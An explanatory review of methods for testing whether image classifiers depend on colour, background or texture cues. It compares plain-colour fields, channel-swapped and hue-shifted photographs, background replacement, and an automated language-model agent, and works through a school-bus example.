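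The networks within each group should differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training images. Margeloiu and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random training seed produced clearly different heatmaps. Testing one network with 20 shades of blue would not reveal this variation.

The rates also depend on what the test is meant to detect. If a network can recognise a ship from either blue or a hull alone, flagging it is correct when testing whether blue is sufficient, but a false alarm when testing whether blue is necessary. A tester should therefore report separate rates for the two claims and for each strength of the planted cue. The threshold for flagging a network must be set using networks other than those being tested. The probe images must also be chosen without checking which ones the networks recognise, since choosing images they already recognised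 guaranteed the high scores on the 48 texture photographs.

Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can be a problem when a network has many classes. Suppose an ImageNet classifier relies on colour for 100 of its 1,000 classes, and the test flags 85 of those but also 15% of the other 900, which is 135 classes. Only 85 of the 220 flagged classes, or 39%, would depend on colour. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would wrongly flag 9 classes, and 90% of the flagged classes would depend on colour.

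## How tests on natural images compare

Testing whether a network would still recognise a school bus painted another colour requires a photograph of a bus with only the colours changed, rather than a plain yellow image. A tester can also change something else in a photograph, such as the scene behind the object. But changing one property of a photograph usually affects others.

### Recolouring the photograph

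Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared school buses with minivans in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They searched for the fewest colour values each photograph needed to keep its label, and turned the rest grey. What remained of the school buses was mostly yellow, while what remained of the minivans was mostly edges. They then swapped the colour channels of the original photographs in two ways. Of the 42 school buses that VGG-16 had labelled correctly, 4 kept their label after one swap and 3 after the other, an average of 8.3%. Of the 21 minivans, 15 and 20 kept theirs, an average of 83.3%.

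In one swap, red takes the values of green, green those of blue, and blue those of red. Pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), becomes (1, 0, 1), which is magenta. The other swap turns yellow into cyan. Both rotate every hue by 120° and leave saturation unchanged, but they change how bright a colour looks. With the usual greyscale weights (about 0.29 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue), yellow has a brightness of 0.88, magenta 0.40 and cyan 0.70. Black lettering therefore stands out less on a magenta bus than on a yellow one, and some buses may have lost their label for that reason.

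Recolouring leaves grey pixels unchanged, so a silver or white minivan hardly changes. This makes minivans a weak comparison, and for the same reason it is unsurprising that all 47 zebras kept their label. Streetcars and tractors are more informative because their paint is often colourful, and they kept their label in 97.6% and 95.9% of cases. VGG-16 can evidently recognise a recoloured vehicle in recoloured surroundings. School buses, unlike tractors, are nearly always the same colour, so colour is a more reliable cue for them during training.

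Some classes were more affected than school buses. No photograph of a potpie, French loaf or Rhodesian ridgeback (a reddish-brown dog) kept its label after either swap. In 80 of the 1,000 classes, at least 75% of the correctly labelled photographs lost their labels.

A network might misclassify a magenta bus because the right colour is missing, because a wrong one is present, or both. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, separated these effects by testing networks on normal, greyscale and wrongly coloured photographs. They used six datasets, including ones of birds, flowers and pets, and made the wrong colours with one of the two channel swaps described above. The drop in accuracy from normal to greyscale photographs shows how much the missing colour matters, and any further drop on wrongly coloured photographs shows the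 harm done by wrong colours.

ResNet-18 and BagNet-9 networks trained from scratch were most accurate on normal photographs, less accurate on greyscale ones and least accurate on ones with the wrong colours. Starting from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet made these differences smaller. Random colour changes during training reduced them further, without raising accuracy on normal photographs. Networks with similar accuracy on normal photographs can therefore depend on colour to different degrees.

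The extra loss on wrong colours may arise partly because the network is less familiar with them. Singh and colleagues measured how far altered versions of the STL-10 images were from the normal photographs, and found a distance of 0.06 for greyscale, 0.10 for swapped channels and 0.3 for photographic negatives. Swapping channels therefore takes the images further from the training data than greyscale does, though not as far as inverting them.

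### Hue shifts and colour casts

Channel swaps test only two large changes of hue. In 2023, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, shifted the hues of ImageNet photographs in steps of 10°. Averaged over all shifts, performance fell by these shares of its original value:

| Network | Average fall |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% |
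| VGG-16 | 22.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 21.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.3% |

Performance dropped most within the first 30° of hue shift and levelled off at around 80°. Swapping channels, which shifts hues by 120°, should therefore have close to the full effect. The loss of more than 90% of the school buses is exceptional compared with VGG-16's average fall of 22.9%.

Mertens and colleagues also compared networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, on its stylised version and on photographs of places. They concluded that sensitivity to colour comes from the architecture rather than the training data. Singh and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, because four architectures behaved similarly on each of their collections, while results differed between collections. The results conflict less than the conclusions, because all four architectures did best on normal colours and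 worst on wrong ones, but the size of the drop could still differ between them, as it did between AlexNet and ResNet-50.

The strongest evidence that sensitivity to hue is not a fixed property of the architecture comes from Mertens and colleagues, who retrained three of the networks with random changes of hue and saturation. Retraining improved the average stability of the networks' answers under hue shifts by 19% for AlexNet, 13% for VGG-16 and 12% for ResNet-18, and ImageNet performance stayed the same.

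These studies count how many predictions change, but the new predictions can also show which labels a colour makes more likely. For *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), De and Pedersen removed colour channels from 49,101 ImageNet photographs. With only the blue channel left, VGG-19's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.6%. Most of the blue photographs received labels for underwater things, such as jellyfish, or for dimly lit night scenes. When the researchers gave every pixel a red hue, the networks tended to predict "pomegranate", "red wine" or "meat market".

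A blue cast over an ordinary photograph can therefore push a network towards labels for typically blue things, as a plain blue image might. The cast also makes the photograph much darker, because blue contributes little to brightness, and this could explain the night scenes. Later networks were more accurate. An EfficientNet-B7 also trained on unlabelled photographs still labelled 63.2% of the blue-only pictures correctly.

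Even the conversion to greyscale differs between studies. Singh and colleagues used a weighted sum of the three channels, while De and Pedersen removed the saturation in a colour model that keeps each pixel's largest channel value. The first method turns pure blue almost black, while the second turns it white. In a photograph of a ship, this could reverse the contrast between hull and water, so a tester needs to report the conversion method as well as the accuracy.

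### Replacing the background

To test whether a network relies on backgrounds, a tester can blank out the object and check whether the network still labels the image correctly, or keep the object and replace the background. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) did both with 32 networks in *Time for a Background Check!*, using 31,801 ImageNet photographs in which the object covered between 5% and 70% of the picture.

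When a white patch covered the object, ResNet-18 labelled 0.89% of the pictures correctly. That is about 283 pictures, compared with about 32 expected from guessing. The highest of the seven accuracies listed is 5.88%, for a large ResNeXt-101 trained on about a billion images. On the original photographs, ResNet-18 labelled 74.3% correctly and the ResNeXt-101 labelled 87.4% correctly.

The more accurate networks generally did better on the background alone, yet they also lost less accuracy when Sehwag and colleagues replaced the background. These results are compatible because the first concerns whether the background is sufficient for classification, and the second whether it is necessary. A more accurate network may extract more evidence from both the background and the object, and so depend less on either.

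The patches sometimes missed objects they should have covered, for example when a photograph shows several ants but the dataset marks only some of them. Sehwag and colleagues therefore compare networks with each other instead of interpreting the absolute figures. But a more accurate network is probably better at recognising an uncovered ant, so part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88% may come from uncovered objects instead of backgrounds.

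Accuracy also depends on what replaces the background. On VOC12, a collection with 20 object classes, it fell from 95% to 75% with a white background and to 46% with a texture. On Caltech101, it fell from 94% to 85% with white and to 74% with a texture. Both replacements remove the original scene, but a texture also adds edges and patterns that can hide the object's outline or suggest another class. The extra 29-point loss on VOC12 therefore shows interference from the texture rather than dependence on the scene.

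Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, provide a toolkit and a large set of ready-made images for such tests. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on real backgrounds, drawn from collections of scenes and textures, or on abstract ones such as white, black and random noise. The set contains 434,121 images, including the unaltered photographs. Accuracies for five of the 13 networks they tested are:

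| Network | Original | Abstract background | Real background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% |

All five networks did worse on real backgrounds than on abstract ones, as expected if they also use the new scene as evidence. The table includes every class, even those whose objects were cut out badly. Piekarek and Szyc had people rate the cut-outs, and for the best-rated classes the loss on real backgrounds fell from 16.1 to 11.0 points for VGG-19 and from 9.5 to 4.9 for ConvNeXt-L. Poor cut-outs may therefore cause a good part of the apparent dependence on backgrounds, although the best-rated classes may also be easier to recognise without a scene.

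On abstract backgrounds, the networks' average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 5.4% for maypoles and from 85.1% to 9.9% for seat belts. Both classes had the lowest rating of those included. Many people would also fail to name a seat belt cut out of a car, because only a strap is left. Other objects became easier to recognise. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 67.3% for hooks and from 62.2% to 81.1% for loudspeakers, probably because the original photographs contained other things that the networks named instead.

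A tester can also generate the new background. *ObjectCompose* (2024) uses text-to-image models to place the objects from ImageNet and COCO photographs in realistic, coloured, textured or adversarial surroundings. With this method, the tester does not need a fixed stock of scenes, but has to check that the model added only what the prompt described.

### Agents that look for the cue themselves

All these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, let a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do this instead. The agent receives a vision model and a class, such as "vase", and works as follows:

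1. It retrieves the real photographs with the highest scores for the class and proposes cues that might explain them, such as flowers in the vase.
2. It writes code that generates new images or edits existing ones to vary the cue, and records the vision model's scores.
3. It revises its list of possible cues and repeats the experiments until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All of them contain the object.
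5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, the agent examines the failures and starts again, for up to ten rounds in total.

Most runs end after two to four rounds. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with 18 kinds of known dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute, such as a bus being red, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing.

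Another language model, GPT-4, compared the agent's descriptions with those of three simpler methods and chose the description in each pair that was closer in meaning to the truth. For strong dependences, it chose the agent's description 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This advantage is modest, and these rates don't show how often either description was correct.

Ten more models depended on two attributes. The agent found both attributes for four of the five models that needed both, such as a wooden bench and a beach setting, but for only one of the five models where either was enough. A version of the agent without steps 4 and 5 never found both. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it finds one attribute that works. When either attribute is enough, tests that remove one cue are also misleading, because the model can still use the other. The success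 rates are very uncertain, though, because there were only five models of each kind.

The benchmark can't be used to check single-colour tests. The known cue is a colour in 25 of its 130 models, but a plain-colour test would miss all 25 by design. For example, a plain red image contains no bus, so the "red bus" model would give it only a low random score. In image classifiers trained on photographs, however, colour can affect the scores without an object being detected first.

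Li and colleagues also applied the agent to CLIP and to YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes. It concluded that CLIP favours teachers in classrooms and that YOLOv8 favours pedestrians near crosswalks. They then checked these claims on real photographs with and without the attribute:

| Class | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
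| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference had the same direction in every case, but it nearly disappeared for wine glasses and doubled for pedestrians. Generated images can show that a cue matters without giving a reliable estimate of how much. The real photographs aren't a perfect standard either, because pedestrians on a street without a crosswalk may also be smaller or darker.

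### An older argument about stimuli

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether to study vision with artificial or natural images. *Nature Neuroscience* published an essay for each side in 2005. In *In praise of artifice*, Rust and Movshon defended controlled stimuli such as gratings, arguing that a natural scene varies in so many ways at once that an experimenter can't easily tell which property caused a cell's response. They proposed building models of the visual system from responses to artificial stimuli, then testing them with natural images.

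In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan argued for using natural stimuli. Visual neurons respond nonlinearly, so their responses to simple patterns may not predict their responses to a natural scene. Natural images can therefore reveal properties that artificial images do not, and any account of vision ultimately has to explain how the visual system handles natural images.

A tester can trace a convolutional filter's response to a plain colour back to the filter's weights, which is hardly possible for a photograph of a bus. But a photograph can reveal a filter that responds only where two colours meet, which no number of single-colour images would do.

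A physiologist can record from a cell for only a limited time, so has to choose stimuli carefully, while a tester can give a network thousands of images of both kinds. The tester can therefore easily adopt Rust and Movshon's division of labour, using plain colours to form a specific prediction, such as "yellow raises the score for school bus", and photographs to test it.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) compared how well photographs and synthetic images help people predict a network's activations. Participants saw images that strongly activated one feature map of the network, either photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate it. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs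 and 82% after seeing synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%.

The new images were photographs too, so the natural examples had the advantage of resembling them. Optimised images are also full of unfamiliar patterns, whereas a plain yellow field is easy to describe. The study therefore supports looking at photographs that activate a unit, but provides little evidence about whether single-colour tests are useful. Engilberge and colleagues had already used both plain colours and photographs to examine the unit tuned to yellow.

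### What each kind of test offers

| | Plain colours and textures | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the cue | exact for colour, looser for texture | other properties often change too |
| Coverage | any colour, every class at once | only classes and scenes with suitable photographs |
| Closeness to training data | far | closer, depending on the alteration |
| Leftover cues | smoothness, borders, small shapes | brightness, cut-out edges, parts of the scene |
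| Cost | minutes, no labels needed | minutes for recolouring, more for cut-outs or agents |

The number of available images affects how precise the results can be. A grid of 729 colours gives a score for every ImageNet class at every colour. For minivans, Wagner and colleagues had only 21 correctly labelled photographs, so each picture changes the result by almost five percentage points. A tester could add minivan photographs from the training set, but the network has already seen those and may recognise them more easily.

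Altered photographs are closer to the training data, which makes a failure easier to interpret, but only if the alteration is mild. A greyscale photograph of a bus still clearly shows a bus. A ball cut from a photograph of a rugby match and pasted onto a beach scene has the wrong lighting and a hard edge, and a network might fail because of either. Photographs with shuffled pieces have the same ambiguity.

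Leftover cues are harder to notice in natural images than in a plain colour, where the tester can list nearly all of them. The image model may add such cues to a generated photograph. Li and colleagues found that their image model nearly always produced a man when they asked for a person wearing a tie. If a tester used such a model to vary the tie's surroundings, nearly every image would still show a man, and a dependence on men would remain hidden. Li's agent found this dependence anyway, but needed more rounds when the image model was biased towards men.

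The agent costs about $3 for a full ten-round run on one class, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. Running it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost at most about $3,000 but take up to 140 days on a single graphics card. Tests with plain colours and channel swaps could first narrow the search to classes that respond strongly to colour.

### The school bus tested both ways

A plain yellow image would show whether yellow raises the logit for "school bus" when no bus is present. The predicted label would be especially misleading for this image, because other ImageNet classes are yellow too. After the channel swaps, images of goldfinches (3.1%) and rapeseed fields (2.1%) kept their label even less often than images of school buses. Plain yellow looks more like a field of rapeseed than a bus, so VGG-16 might well label the image "rapeseed" even if the logit for "school bus" rose sharply.

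Swapping the channels shows whether the network still recognises a bus when its colours are wrong. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| Yellow field raises "school bus" | Recoloured buses lose their label | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yellow is evidence by itself, and most buses need it |
| yes | no | yellow is evidence, but the rest of the bus is enough |
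| no | yes | yellow works only together with other parts of a bus, or the new colours did the damage |
| no | no | no sign that the network uses yellow for this class |

If the yellow field raises the score but recoloured buses keep their label, the network may still mistake other yellow objects for school buses. A tester can check this with images of yellow lorries and excavators. If neither the yellow field nor the recolouring has an effect, yellow could still matter for buses that are hard to see.

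If a network stops recognising buses when they are recoloured, repeating the test in greyscale can show whether it needs yellow. A network that recognises grey buses but not magenta ones doesn't need yellow, so the wrong colour must have caused the failure. If it also fails on grey buses, and a plain yellow image has no effect, yellow probably matters only in combination with other features. An image of yellow panels with black stripes but no bus outline would show whether yellow has an effect only with the whole bus or also with just some of its details.

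Most recoloured buses lost their label in VGG-16, so the swaps leave two possibilities for that network. Nobody seems to have published its logits for a yellow field, so it isn't known which is right. Wagner and colleagues gave the same network a uniform grey image, and its output had an entropy of 6.31, compared with a maximum of 6.91 for 1,000 equally likely classes. This is as spread out as an even choice among about 550 classes, so VGG-16 has no dominant default class on grey, which makes grey a good baseline for a test with yellow. GoogLeNet's entropy was only 4.08, equivalent to about 59 classes.

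No published study seems to have tested the same network on both plain colours and recoloured photographs of the same class. Carletti and colleagues gave the same networks pixel-averaged images and photographs with coloured borders, but the borders added a colour without removing one. Sehwag and colleagues tested whether backgrounds were sufficient and whether they were necessary, using altered photographs for both tests. Geirhos and colleagues gave four networks both texture photographs and silhouettes without texture, but the way they selected the texture photographs fixed the result for those photographs in advance.

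A full test of the school bus would use the same four colours for the fields and the buses: yellow, grey, and the magenta and cyan that the swaps produce. Ideally, it would recolour only the bus, using an outline like those that Piekarek and Szyc used for their cut-outs, so that the road and sky stay normal. Suppose it gives these scores for "school bus", each measured as the logit minus the average of all logits for that image:

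| | Yellow | Grey | Magenta | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain field | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bus in that colour | 12 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Changing grey to yellow adds 3 points both with and without the bus, so the plain fields correctly predict how much yellow contributes to this photograph. Changing grey to magenta removes 1 point on the plain field but 4 points on the bus. The extra loss depends on the rest of the bus, and weaker contrast around the lettering is one possible cause.

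If the strongest rival class scores 7 on every version of the bus, the network recognises the yellow and grey buses but not the magenta and cyan ones. A tester who only swapped the channels would conclude that the network can't recognise a school bus without yellow, even though "school bus" still scores 2 points above the rival class on the grey version.
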